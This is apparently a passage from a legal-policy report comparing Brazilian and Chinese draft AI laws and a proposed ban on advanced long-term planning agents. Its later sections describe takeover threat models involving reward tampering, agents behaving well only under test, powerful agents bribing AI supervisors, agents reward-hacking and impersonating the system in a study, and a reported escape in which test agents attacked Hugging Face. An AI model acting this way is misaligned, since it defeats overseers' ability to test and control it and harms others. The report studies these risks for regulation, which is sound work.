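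By mid-2026 the bill was stuck because deputies disagreed with parts of the Senate's text. Ribeiro was looking for a compromise that would not have to go back to the Senate, according to Diário do Nordeste's *Projetos sobre IA ganham força no Congresso*. That was difficult because a bill normally returns to the Senate if the Chamber amends it, and TNOnline's *Câmara vai votar a IA, diz Motta* predicted that the committee would amend this one.

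Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, said in late May that he hoped to see Ribeiro's report on 9 June and a vote by the end of June. He complained that some people wanted to wait until 2027. On 9 June he postponed the vote, saying that the Chamber was still drafting its text and needed to talk to the Senate first, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). In July Congress put the vote off until after the October general elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Brazil therefore went into the campaign without a general AI law, though the Superior Electoral Court had imposed its own requirements on AI for the elections.

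The bill as filed would take effect one year after publication. If the final law keeps that delay, nobody will have to comply before late 2027, five years after the commission finished its draft.

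## China: two scholars' drafts of a national AI law

In 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would prepare an AI law. Two groups of scholars wrote complete drafts without waiting for the official one. A research project at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published the Model Artificial Intelligence Law in August 2023 and has revised it twice. It would require a government permit for every type of AI on an official list. In March 2024 seven scholars, most of them from law schools, published a draft with no permit system of its own. It would put extra duties on "critical AI" and completely exempt free open-source AI.

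Neither group wrote a clause on AI agents, but both defined AI broadly enough to include them. The usual Chinese word for an agent, 智能体, does not occur in the first version of the Model Law, and the nearest provision in the 2024 draft deals with social media bots. The Model Law's definition of AI comes close to describing agents. It covers automated systems that operate "with a degree of autonomy", serve particular goals and can influence the physical or virtual environment.

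### Applying for a permit

*Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), published by DigiChina in English and Chinese, would have a new National AI Office write and regularly update a "negative list", a public list of activities that need a permit. The Office would consider how important a type of AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if somebody attacked, altered, destroyed or illegally obtained or used it. It would have to publish the list at least six months before the law took effect.

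These criteria suit a system that criminals might hijack, but they fit the landlord's heating agent less well, because nobody attacked it or used it illegally before the pipes burst. The Office could perhaps still list such agents because of their economic importance, but the drafters seem to have been thinking of hostile outsiders.

If the list includes agents that control equipment in electricity networks, a company that wants to build one needs a permit before it starts research and development. The applicant must be a legal person established in China and headed by a Chinese citizen, so an individual programmer cannot apply and a foreign firm would need a Chinese subsidiary. The company must have specialists in quality control, safety, human supervision and compliance. It also needs systems for data security and ethics review, technical measures that keep the AI safe and controllable,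 an emergency plan, and enough money and premises for the work.

The company sends the Office evidence of all this, along with technical documentation and a safety assessment. Article 26 requires the same documents whether the applicant wants to begin research or sell a finished product. An applicant who wants to begin research must therefore assess the safety of an agent that it has not yet built. The Office might accept an assessment of the plan, but the article does not provide for that.

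Once the Office accepts the application, it has ten working days to check that the papers are complete. It can ask for missing papers, and it treats the application as withdrawn if the company does not supply them and has no good reason. It must decide within 45 days of acceptance, or 55 if it extends the deadline and explains why. If it refuses, it must do so in writing and give reasons. The draft does not specify what happens if the Office misses the deadline, and it has no clause on appeals against a refusal.

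Eight weeks is quick for a decision about an electricity network. It is feasible because the Office mainly reviews documents, whereas Scherer's agency would have run its own tests on each system.

A successful applicant gets a permit for a fixed period and scope, and must display the permit number on the product. It must apply again if technical improvements, new uses or new groups of users change the risk. This rule handles agents that change after approval better than Scherer's act did, because it applies whenever the risk changes, regardless of who or what caused the change. But the company has to notice the change, which is hard when an agent keeps learning or a customer puts it to a new use.

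The Office can suspend a permit if the holder breaks the law and this leads to a major safety incident, or if incidents or penalties keep occurring. It can revoke the permit if the holder misses the deadline for correcting the problems, or has another incident or penalty after the suspension.

A company that works without a permit must stop, and the Office can fine it up to 4% of its previous year's revenue. A start-up that had no revenue that year would therefore face no fine. The general penalty clause avoids this gap because its maximum for serious cases is either RMB 50 million (about $7 million) or 4% of revenue.

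The cross-references in the penalty clauses are also unreliable. The permit penalty cites Article 32, which lets members of the public ask the Office questions, instead of Article 24, which bans working without a permit. The general clause covers Articles 34 to 51, so it omits the duty in Article 33 to test AI before release but includes Article 51, which sets out the Office's own responsibilities. An official drafter could easily fix these errors, but if they remained, companies would use them to challenge fines.

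AI that is not on the list needs no permit, but its provider (whoever offers it commercially or to the public) must register it within ten working days of launch by filing its details with the authorities, including a safety self-assessment. Officials check only that the papers are complete. The company that provides the heating agent would have to file, but the landlord who uses it would not.

### Human control and the National AI Office

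Article 4 of the Model Law sets out a general principle that people must be able to supervise and control AI continuously, but no penalty clause refers to it. The enforceable rule is in Article 50, which applies only to providers on the negative list and requires that people be able to intervene or take over at any time during their systems' "automated operation". DigiChina uses "automated" to translate 自主, which is closer to "autonomous", so the original clause is more clearly about agents. The clause guarantees that someone can take over, but this helps only if that person notices that something is wrong.

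Several other duties would apply to every agent, including the landlord's heating agent. DigiChina's text requires all providers to keep automatic logs, whereas Brazil's commission required them only for high-risk systems. If an agent causes an incident and the developer finds that the fault arose during development, the developer must warn the other providers and suspend or withdraw the product until it has solved the problem. One burst pipe could therefore require the developer to suspend the heating agent in every building that uses it. This duty to warn and suspend is probably the draft's most useful provision for agents, because copies of the same agent tend to make the same mistake.

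The National AI Office would write rules and standards, monitor risks and investigate violations. If it found a serious risk, or if an incident had occurred, it could summon the company, demand changes and require an outside audit. It could also order the company to suspend the activity if it thought harm might follow. This power does not depend on the negative list, so the Office, unlike Lord Holmes's AI Authority, could have the heating agent switched off.

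One article covers foundation models, the large AI models that other firms adapt to many purposes. Their developers must manage security risks, set rules for firms that build on their models, and stop serving firms that seriously break the law. They must also set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise development, and publish a social responsibility report every year. Many agents run on somebody else's foundation model, so the duty to stop service gives the authorities a second way to halt an agent. The draft does not define a foundation model, and it has no compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a law applies.

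### Who pays under the Model Law

Article 66 presumes that a developer or provider is at fault if its AI causes damage and it failed to carry out its duties under the law. The company must then pay unless it proves that it was not at fault. Read literally, the article requires the shopkeeper to show first that the developer breached a duty, for example by never testing the heating agent in freezing weather. This would be as hard for her to prove as ordinary negligence. The presumption would then help her only against a developer that had broken a rule but claimed to have a good excuse.

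A court could read the article more generously and require the developer to show that it had complied. If the developer showed this, the shopkeeper would still bear the loss. The article has no rule making users liable, so any claim against the landlord would depend on existing law. The draft also has no rule on attribution.

### Criticism and two revisions

Webster and Zhou's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, a forum DigiChina published the same month, contains comments by five specialists on the first version. Jason Zhou and Mingli Shi both pointed out that the law's effect depends on what the Office puts on the negative list, and that the draft gives little guidance on what to include. Shi warned that a long or vague list could hold back the technology.

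Shi also doubted that a new office would end the rivalry between regulators, which Chinese writers compare to nine dragons governing the same water. China's Personal Information Protection Law gave one agency a coordinating role, but several others still supervise privacy. The new office would therefore need clearly defined powers, and existing agencies would have to lose some of theirs. Hunter Dorwart, of the law firm Bird & Bird, expected companies to struggle with overlapping filings and security assessments under the AI and data laws. Qiheng Chen welcomed the duty on developers to help the firms that use their AI models, but objected that the draft made no allowance for open-source developers, who may be researchers without the money for continuous compliance.

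Johanna Costigan, a writer, took a more favorable view in the forum. She preferred the draft to the open letters on AI risk that Western executives had signed, because the scholars had at least written a whole law.

The drafters released *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) on 16 April 2024. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reported that government advisers on AI legislation helped write it. Zhou Hui, who leads the project, explained the case for a negative list in 杨, 张 and colleagues (2024), *人工智能法*, a set of short essays by drafters of both Chinese texts. He argued that AI changes so quickly that unclear risk grades would raise companies' costs and leave them unable to plan, whereas a list tells them whether they need a permit.

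That is a fair point about a finished list, but Zhou and Shi were worried about how the Office would write it. In the University of Cologne's *Q&A with the creators of China's expert draft AI law*, the drafters added social stability and environmental protection to the interests that the Office should consider. The harm must still come from attack, tampering, destruction, theft or illegal use, so these criteria do not clearly cover an agent that causes damage on its own initiative.

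Version 2.0 also requires less registration. Providers outside the list must file only if they have more than a certain number of users, and companies that only do research and development need not file at all. Zhou Hui aimed to reduce costs while still covering the main risks. The number of users is a reasonable measure of risk for a chatbot that might spread false information, but a poor one for agents, because an agent with a single customer can move a lot of money or run a dangerous machine.

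In the revision, the drafters respond most directly to Chen's objection about open source. Someone who supplies a free, open-source module is not liable for the damage it causes if they clearly disclosed its functions and risks. The supplier of a complete open-source AI system can have its liability reduced or cancelled only if it proves it had strict enough governance and safety measures. The drafters also added tax incentives and compliance guidelines for open source, and "AI special zones", where cities would have more freedom to write their own rules.

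Zhou Hui used the same nine-dragons proverb as Shi to defend a single regulator, and version 2.0 sets out that regulator's duties more fully. The drafters answered the general worry about overlap by comparing existing Chinese rules to "patches" and their law to a "tailored suit". This leaves unclear which assessment a company should do when the law and the existing rules both require one. Under version 2.0, developers and providers can appeal a refused permit through an official review or in court. Other people whose rights are directly affected can also use either route, for instance to demand stricter supervision.

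Version 3.0 followed on 29 March 2025, according to 杨's *让知产力绽放新质生产力|智能向善的新解法* in the newspaper Legal Daily. It appears to be the latest. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, keeps the negative list and adds protection for whistleblowers, rights for end users and help for small firms. It would also require officials to assess whether new and existing policies still suit the technology. A "safe harbour" would limit the liability of generative AI providers, partly because it can be hard to establish what caused a harm. The drafters' summary of the changes does not mention agents.

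The safe harbour builds on an intellectual property rule in version 2.0. A provider whose AI system infringes copyright can avoid joint liability if it labels AI-generated content, warns users against infringement, has internal rules on the subject and runs a complaints procedure. The drafters took the idea partly from judgments of the Guangzhou Internet Court. Such conditions work for images and text, where the rights holder can complain and have the content removed, but a complaints procedure does much less for someone whose shop has already been flooded.

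### "Critical AI" in the 2024 draft

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) took a different approach in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. The seven drafters came from six universities and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute. Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, explained their priorities in the essays by 杨 and colleagues. Because China is a "leading chaser" in AI, she wrote, the law should lighten most companies' duties and concentrate on a few systems. She quoted a Chinese official slogan that the greatest insecurity is a failure to develop.

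Critical AI covers three main types of system:

- AI in critical information infrastructure
- AI with a significant effect on personal rights such as life, freedom and dignity
- foundation models that reach "a certain level" of compute, parameters and scale of use

The last of these is a compute threshold without the number. Other laws could add further types.

The government would identify critical AI and announce the results, and the provider would have to register within seven working days of being notified. Developers and providers of critical AI would need a security department and a named person in charge, and would have to assess the risks at least once a year. They would also have to give users a practical way to supervise the system, and have an emergency plan that they activate immediately after an incident. The draft allows them to interrupt the system's operation when necessary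 but does not require them to.

The duties for all other AI are lighter. Developers and providers must assess risks before launch and again after significant changes, check for vulnerabilities, keep logs and report major incidents. A provider that finds a customer using its service illegally must act, suspending the customer if necessary.

The draft limits what AI may decide in particular sectors. Government bodies, courts and doctors may use an AI system's decisions only "as a reference", so an agent could prepare a judgment or a diagnosis but not issue one. Employers may not dismiss or punish workers based on AI alone. Anyone whose rights an AI system may significantly affect can reject a decision made only by AI and ask for a new one involving people. Article 11 of the Brazilian text instead depends on how dangerous or reversible a decision is, whatever the sector. The Chinese approach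 is easier to apply, but it sets no such limits for an agent that trades shares or runs a boiler.

Autonomous vehicles need licences for testing, sale and operation. Companies that provide social media bots must control the amount and quality of what the bots post, and users may not manipulate opinion about products with them. The bot clause is the only one aimed at software that acts on its own online, and it deals with content, so a bot that hacks a rival's website would fall under the general duties.

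### Value alignment as a legal duty

Article 77 requires developers of general-purpose AI to ensure that it is safe and trustworthy "through value alignment and other technical means". Value alignment means getting an AI system to act in line with human values and intentions. Developers must also assess safety regularly, make the AI more transparent and report the results to the authorities.

The article's English heading refers to AGI, which usually means AI that matches people across most tasks, but its definition is much wider. It covers AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in multiple fields, so it would probably include ordinary chatbots and most general-purpose agents, whether or not they count as critical AI.

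A duty to align an agent matters because it concerns what the agent tries to do, which permits and registers affect only indirectly. But the draft does not specify whose values count or how a developer could show that its agent was aligned. "Ensure" could mean that a developer is in breach whenever its agent misbehaves, or only that it must use whatever alignment technique is standard at the time. The authorities would eventually have to choose a reading, because they could fine a company up to RMB 50 million or 5% of revenue for a serious breach. The reporting duty is more practical, because officials would at least see the test results.

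### Liability and insurance in the 2024 draft

A provider of ordinary AI pays for damage if it failed to carry out its duties under the law. A provider of critical AI pays unless it proves that it was not at fault. The victim does not have to show a breach first, which makes this presumption of fault stronger than the one in the Model Law. Other laws may cap the compensation, but not for a developer or provider that acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Users are liable if they were at fault.

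The draft defines critical AI by its effects but also has officials identify it, and it does not settle whether a victim can rely on the definition alone. The tenant poisoned by carbon monoxide would argue that the heating agent counts as critical AI because it affected her life. The provider would reply that the government never put it in that category.

The draft also lets victims of a defective AI product claim compensation from its producer and seller under product liability law. A company that knew of significant safety risks and did nothing may have to pay punitive damages in serious cases. When an agent built on a foundation model causes harm, the firms that built, supplied or used the agent are responsible. The foundation model's supplier shares liability only if it knew or should have known about the illegal activity and failed to act. If the model is open source, its supplier does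 not share liability.

The state would encourage insurance but not require it. An insurer could inspect the developer's or provider's safety measures, recommend improvements, and raise the premium or end the contract if the company neglected them. Victims could claim directly from the insurer. If a provider owed an injured tenant RMB 10 million, had a policy worth RMB 6 million and otherwise owned only RMB 1 million, the tenant would receive RMB 7 million instead of RMB 1 million.

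Article 91 may go further than its drafters intended. Where AI "causes damages to others" and a provider or user has insured it, the article entitles victims to payment from the insurer and does not mention fault. Read literally, it would let the shopkeeper recover even though everybody took care. Insurers would argue that a liability policy pays only when the policyholder is liable, and they would probably win. Either way, a provider that does not care about its victims can choose not to buy insurance.

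### Permission, liability and exemptions compared

| | Model Law 1.0 | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Prior permission | Permit to develop or supply anything on the negative list | Licence only where another law requires one |
| Registration | All providers outside the list | Providers of critical AI |
| Provider's liability | Presumed fault, apparently only after a breach of duty | Breach of duty; presumed fault for critical AI |
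| User's liability | No rule | Liable if at fault |
| Exemptions | None for research, open source or private use | Research, free open-source AI and private use |

The Model Law requires a company to get the Office's permission before launching an agent on the negative list, while the 2024 draft lets most companies launch after assessing themselves. The government then decides which systems are critical. Zhang prefers adjustable grades because officials can update them as the technology develops. The Office could also update a negative list, so the practical difference is that under the 2024 draft a dangerous agent may already be in use when officials first consider it.

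Neither draft adopts strict liability, so when no one was negligent, the victim bears the loss unless product liability or insurance covers it. The Brazilian commission's text would have made the developer and deployer of a high-risk system pay in such cases.

The exemptions make the biggest difference for agents. Han Xuzhi, one of the 2024 drafters, explained them in the essays by 杨 and colleagues. Han argued that risk assessments would be too great a burden for university laboratories, and that people who release open-source AI cannot control what others do with it. Han also argued that the law should address unequal digital power and leave what people do at home to the Civil Code. Military users cannot report to civilian regulators, Han wrote, so the Central Military Commission would write separate rules for them.

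The argument about research holds as long as the experiment stays in the laboratory. Han would exempt only research that does not lead to a product or service for others. But an experimental agent with internet access can damage other people's computers before it becomes a product.

The exemption for open source is harder to defend. Developers lose control of what they release, which is a reason to exempt them but also makes a dangerous agent hard to recall. Under the 2024 draft, the developer of a free open-source foundation model would apparently be exempt from the duties on critical AI and the alignment duty, however powerful the model was. A hobbyist who ran an agent built on it at home would also be outside the law. Version 2.0 of the Model Law makes relief depend on disclosure or safety measures, which at least gives the developer a reason to look for problems before release.

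### What the state adopted instead

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law for submission to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. The 2025 plan replaced it with a promise to advance legislation for the "sound development of AI", according to Geopolitechs (2025). Zhang Linghan wrote in Legal Daily that the change did not make an AI law less urgent. She noted that other laws, including the Stamp Tax Law, had passed after dropping out of the annual plans. However, the new wording does not commit the government to any particular statute.

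Some legislators still wanted an AI law, and in 2025 Quan Heng and several other deputies proposed one that would ban some practices, regulate high-risk systems strictly and set lighter rules for the rest. Their proposal is closer to the European and Brazilian approach than to either scholars' draft, because neither draft lists banned uses.

By 2026 the official language was a little stronger. The State Council's plan called for faster progress on AI legislation, according to *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a commentary on Chinese policy. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in a Hong Kong journal, assumes that drafting will go ahead and warns against building the law around a list of risks, because types of AI differ so much in their abilities. But Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that no official draft has appeared.

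Delay could make the scholars' drafts obsolete, as happened to an earlier draft law on personal information. A government office asked Academy scholars to work on that law in the early 2000s, and they produced a text in 2005, but the project then stalled for years. According to Webster and Zhou, little of that text is visible in the law that took effect in 2021, because both technology and law had changed.

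China has regulated AI mostly through narrower rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-generated content. Some of these rules already work a little like a permit system. In June 2025, according to Geopolitechs, Shanghai's internet regulator announced penalties against three companies that had resumed generative AI services without approval or adequate security measures after officials ordered the services offline.

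The legislature added a provision on AI to the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to Xu's *Regulating AI and Strengthening Legal Liability* (2025). The draft at second reading provided for support for AI research, better ethical standards and stronger risk monitoring, according to Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025). Legal 500 finds no detailed duties for companies in the new provision, but expects it to serve as a basis for later rules.

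China's trial measures on ethics review matter more for agents because they require outside experts to review AI capable of highly autonomous decision-making, and companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file their algorithms, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. The expert review is the closest equivalent in Chinese rules to the Model Law's permit for agents, which a National AI Office would review instead. Unlike the Model Law's criteria for the negative list, the measures also refer directly to autonomy.

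In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, published draft rules for AI that imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally with people. 贾 and 龙 (2026) note in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* that the regulator had to base the draft on other statutes because China has no law specifically on AI. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents. The rules presumably don't cover an agent that books plumbers without imitating a human personality or interacting emotionally with people.

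The government also wants people to use agents. In August 2025 it set a target of more than 70% uptake for agents and new smart devices by 2027, and 90% by 2030, according to Mayer Brown's *Artificial Intelligence a Brave New World* (2025). In April 2026 it blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes general-purpose agents, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal.

The first national policy specifically on agents came just over two weeks later. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), dated 8 May, names the agency, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology as its joint authors. In the translation edited by the China newsletter Sinocism, the policy defines agents as intelligent systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact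 and act autonomously. This definition is clearer than anything in the two scholars' drafts. But "implementation opinions" are government policy, not a statute, so a Chinese shopkeeper with a flooded shop would still have to sue under the Civil Code.

In June 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation held a press conference on standards for connecting agents to one another, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits and Tree. The same month, the financial regulator issued guidance on developing and using AI safely in banks and insurance companies.

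## A ban on building agents that cannot be safely tested

In April 2024 five researchers argued in the journal *Science* that nobody can find out whether certain advanced agents are safe, and that governments should therefore forbid developers to build them. Scherer's proposal and China's Model Law both depend on somebody being able to find out whether a system is safe. Scherer's agency would test AI systems before certifying them, and the Model Law would have officials read a company's own safety assessment.

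"Regulating advanced artificial agents" is an article by the computer scientists Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the legal scholars Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield. It is a blueprint for a statute, and they do not appear to have published a bill based on it. The main rule, quoted in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), an announcement from CHAI, the research centre where Cohen was a fellow, is that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs". The resources needed to build them should also be under "stringent controls". An LTPA, or long-term planning agent, is roughly an AI system designed to prefer the plans it expects to serve a goal best over a long time.

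### From reward to takeover

The case for the ban draws on an earlier paper by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward". The paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program takes actions, observes the results and receives a numerical reward. The program learns to choose actions that bring more reward.

Cohen and Hutter explained the argument for general readers in The Conversation in 2022, using a thought experiment. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures, without error, how good the world is. A camera films the box, and the agent's reward is whatever number the camera records. The designers hope that the agent will improve the world to raise the number. Cohen said in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* that designers can't just type in "make the world better",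 because nobody knows how to turn that sentence into a program that selects actions accordingly.

Two explanations fit the agent's experience equally well. Reward may match the number on the box, or it may match the number that reaches the camera. A capable agent can test this by putting a paper with a different number in front of the camera. The experiment is worthwhile even if the agent thinks the camera explanation is unlikely. Suppose the box shows 0.6, the agent expects one reward a day for 1,000 days, and it gives the camera explanation a 10% chance. If that explanation is right, a paper with a 1 on it adds 0.4 a day, or about 400 in total, so the expected gain is about 40. If it is wrong, the agent has wasted only a little effort.

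The camera explanation is right, so the agent then tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays and interfering humans could all stop it. The agent can always reduce the risk further by spending more energy on protecting the camera, which puts it in competition with people for all the usable energy on Earth. Cohen and Hutter conclude that people would lose this competition and not survive.

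This conclusion depends on several assumptions, which Cohen set out there and in an interview with the Center for AI Policy Podcast in September 2024:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do.
- It acts rationally under uncertainty, so it gathers information when the information is worth more than it costs.
- It does not rule out in advance that tampering with its own input could bring high reward.
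- Such experiments are not extremely costly.
- Some course of action open to the agent would give it control of human infrastructure.
- A sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a direct contest.

The landlord's heating agent fails several of these, since no sequence of boiler settings leads to control of the power grid.

The third assumption is the most disputable. Many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them whatever experiences they wanted, so an intelligent being need not pursue its own reward signal. The presenters of Hear This Idea raised a related objection, that a trained agent may not pursue reward at all and might only have habits that happened to earn reward in training. Cohen admitted on the Center for AI Policy Podcast that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why people differ from his agents. But he expected agents that consider every possible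 source of reward to perform better in a complicated world, so the most capable agents would be likely to meet the assumption. That is a reasonable guess about which designs will succeed, but it doesn't show that today's training methods produce such agents.

LawZero's profile *Michael Cohen* limits the claim to algorithms that explicitly plan over the long term using a learned model of the world. The profile adds that Cohen looks for designs that break one of the assumptions, "with some success".

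### Why passing a test proves little

One way to test whether an agent would escape human control is to give it a real chance to escape, but an agent that is dangerous and capable enough will then escape. The alternative is a fake chance, such as a simulated network that the agent takes for the real internet. This works only until an agent recognizes the simulation. Such an agent can work out that people will release it only if it passes, so it behaves well during the test.

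Suppose a regulator thinks a new agent is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that safe agents always pass safety tests. If a dangerous agent that cannot recognise tests passes only 10% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the agent is safe from 50% to about 91%. If a dangerous agent recognises every test and always passes, the chance stays at 50%, however many tests the regulator runs.

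Cohen warned that researchers might publish hundreds of papers showing that a method of tricking agents worked, all of them on agents that could not recognise a test. A regulator could learn nothing from those papers about the first agent that could recognise one. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, adds that an agent could pass more simply, without recognising the test, by behaving harmlessly until a fixed date, by which time its developer would have released it. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, compares agents that behave well only under test to people at job interviews.

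Cohen also did not think that AI supervisors could replace tests. Some developers hope to have a weaker AI system oversee a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. If all of them are reinforcement learners, he argued, the strongest could take control of the reward system and give every supervisor the maximum reward, which is more than any human could offer them. The supervisors would only have to do nothing, so the plan would not require an elaborate conspiracy.

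### What the law would prohibit

The ban has two conditions. The system must be a long-term planning agent, and it must be "dangerously capable".

The definition, as the podcast's host read it to Cohen, describes a long-term planning agent as an algorithm that is designed to produce plans and prefers one plan to another when it expects the first to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". Cohen's main example is a reinforcement learner trained on long tasks. The definition avoids Scherer's problem with the stamping machine, because the machine does not compare plans, but it would probably include a heating agent designed to minimise the gas bill over a whole winter. That agent would remain legal because it is far from capable of escaping human control, so the ban would not help the shopkeeper.

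Judging capability is harder, because the law has to apply before the system exists. The proposal, as Osogami quotes it, would treat systems as dangerously capable if developers train them "with enough resources to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities". Cohen said on the podcast that officials would list the abilities an agent would need to escape control and take over infrastructure, then estimate what resources and what kind of training could produce them. A compute threshold is one crude way to express that estimate. The word "potentially" puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, because a project would be unlawful if nobody could rule out that it would produce a dangerous agent.

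Unlike the Model Law with its negative list, the *Science* proposal offers no permit for dangerously capable planners. They would be illegal at least until researchers find a way to verify that one is safe. Cohen wanted governments to relax the ban when that happens.

Cohen said the proposal also had "other machinery" to make the ban enforceable. Controls on resources are the most important part of it, because an official can count chips more easily than judge an algorithm. A statute would also need reporting duties, since officials cannot add up unreported computation. To be useful, reports should come before a large training run, and from the data centre as well as the developer, who has a reason to stay quiet. As an interim measure, Cohen also suggested more openness about the safety tests that big companies run, required by law if necessary.

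Russell (2023) told a US Senate committee that breaking basic safety requirements should lead to removal from the market. Removal would work for a faulty chatbot, but it would come too late for an agent that might escape during training, so the law would have to make it an offence to start training such an agent. Fines alone would be a weak deterrent, because a company close to building a very profitable agent might treat even a large fine as a business expense. Penalties for the executives who approved the training would be harder to dismiss.

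### One training project under two thresholds

A company might want an agent to run a mail-order business. It first trains an AI model with 200 billion parameters to imitate 20 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of human text. Osogami gives a common rule of thumb for the computation this takes: six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. That comes to 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The same rule gives about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024.

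The company then puts the system through thousands of simulated years of trading and rewards it for the profit at the end of each year. This stage uses another 0.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for a total of 3 × 10²⁵.

Osogami points out that the authors did not specify what resources would be sufficient. One possible threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities", though this triggers extra duties rather than a ban. Another is 10²⁶ FLOP, which other researchers had recommended as the mark of a sufficiently dangerous AI model.

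| Project | Total FLOP | Long-term planning agent? | Ban above 10²⁵ | Ban above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of text only | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | No | Lawful | Lawful |
| Imitation, then rewards for yearly profit | 3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Unlawful | Lawful |
| The same with four times the parameters and four times the computation | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Imitation, then rewards for results within ten minutes | 3 × 10²⁵ | Probably not | Lawful | Lawful |

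Cohen would permit a system that imitates human text, however much computation it used. He accepted that predicting human text very well might take more intelligence than any human has. But the system would use that intelligence to produce what a person would have written, so it would be no better than that person at achieving a goal. He also conceded that further training might redirect the hidden ability towards another objective, perhaps easily.

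That concession creates a drafting problem. If the company had bought the imitator from another firm instead of training it, the company's own share of the computation would be 0.6 × 10²⁵, below even the lower threshold. The statute would have to count all the computation used to make the finished agent, as the EU's presumption does. It would also have to address imitators that anyone can download. The 2024 Chinese draft exempts free open-source AI, but under this proposal a powerful open imitator would be a resource for building a prohibited agent. Cohen was willing to restrict such releases when the risk was substantial, and compared studying dangerous AI models in the open to releasing pathogens so that scientists can study them in the wild.

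The ten-minute version is lawful because its horizon is short, but a short horizon alone would not make it safe, because a capable agent might do a lot of damage in ten minutes if that raised its reward. Cohen's own short-horizon design, which he calls Boxed Myopic AI, also requires a sealed room. A person inside the room talks to the agent, and the agent's rewards stop counting before the door opens. The agent might understand how to influence the outside world but would gain nothing by doing so. Such an agent would be nearly useless to the mail-order company, and Cohen acknowledged that it would be inconvenient for many commercial uses because it could not interact with the economy at high frequency.

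### Current agents and the definition

In 2024 Cohen described chatbots as an "unholy hybrid", meaning that they were technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones whose strength came from imitating human text. That description is less reassuring now that developers routinely use reinforcement learning to train AI models for long tasks. A company that rewards a coding agent for finishing a day's software project has arguably designed it to prefer the plans that work best over that day.

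The definition gives no figure for "a long time horizon", so it is unclear whether a day counts. Osogami describes long-term planning agents as something that current trends could eventually lead to, and as far more effective planners than humans, but the definition itself does not require superhuman planning. Read literally, it would cover many current products, and almost none of them would be exempt as pure imitators. The ban's reach would then depend almost entirely on the capability threshold. Cohen was very uncertain about that threshold, and in the same sentence suggested a safe level of ten to the "20 something" FLOP and then perhaps ten to the "30 something". The mail-order agent would be far above the bottom of that range and tens of thousands of times below 10³⁰.

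*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives some support to the worry about rewards. It describes an experiment in which AI agents ran jobs on a shared computing cluster. The researchers ran each AI model 100 times in each of two roles and looked for reward hacking, or getting a good score by subverting the task. Some agents altered another agent's jobs or sent it messages that impersonated the system. But one AI model was responsible for most of this, so reinforcement learning does not seem to produce the behaviour uniformly. The researchers caught the behaviour in an environment they had deliberately made permissive, so failing a test is still informative even if passing one is not.

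A much more serious case followed in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an investigation by the evaluation group METR found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had carried out the attack. This confirms half of the dilemma behind the proposed ban, that testing a capable agent can be dangerous. It is weaker evidence for the other half, that a dangerous agent could behave well in testing and wait for its release, because these agents misbehaved during the test.

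### The objections

Critics of the proposal mostly accept that advanced agents may be dangerous but disagree about what to measure. Osogami agrees that agents may recognise tests and calls the case against building these planners compelling. He objects that training compute leaves out the thinking an agent does after training. The mail-order company could have its agent compare a hundred plans before each decision instead of considering just one. The agent might become much more capable, but its training compute would stay at 3 × 10²⁵.

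He argues that adding the computation used at run time would not solve this. Researchers know less about how run-time computation affects ability, and several people may run copies of one agent without knowing about each other. An agent can also store its results for another to use later, and for agents that keep learning, training never clearly ends. He would limit the number of consecutive actions that an agent may take on its own. In the simplest version, if experience shows that sequences of 99 actions have a very low risk, the law would allow 100.

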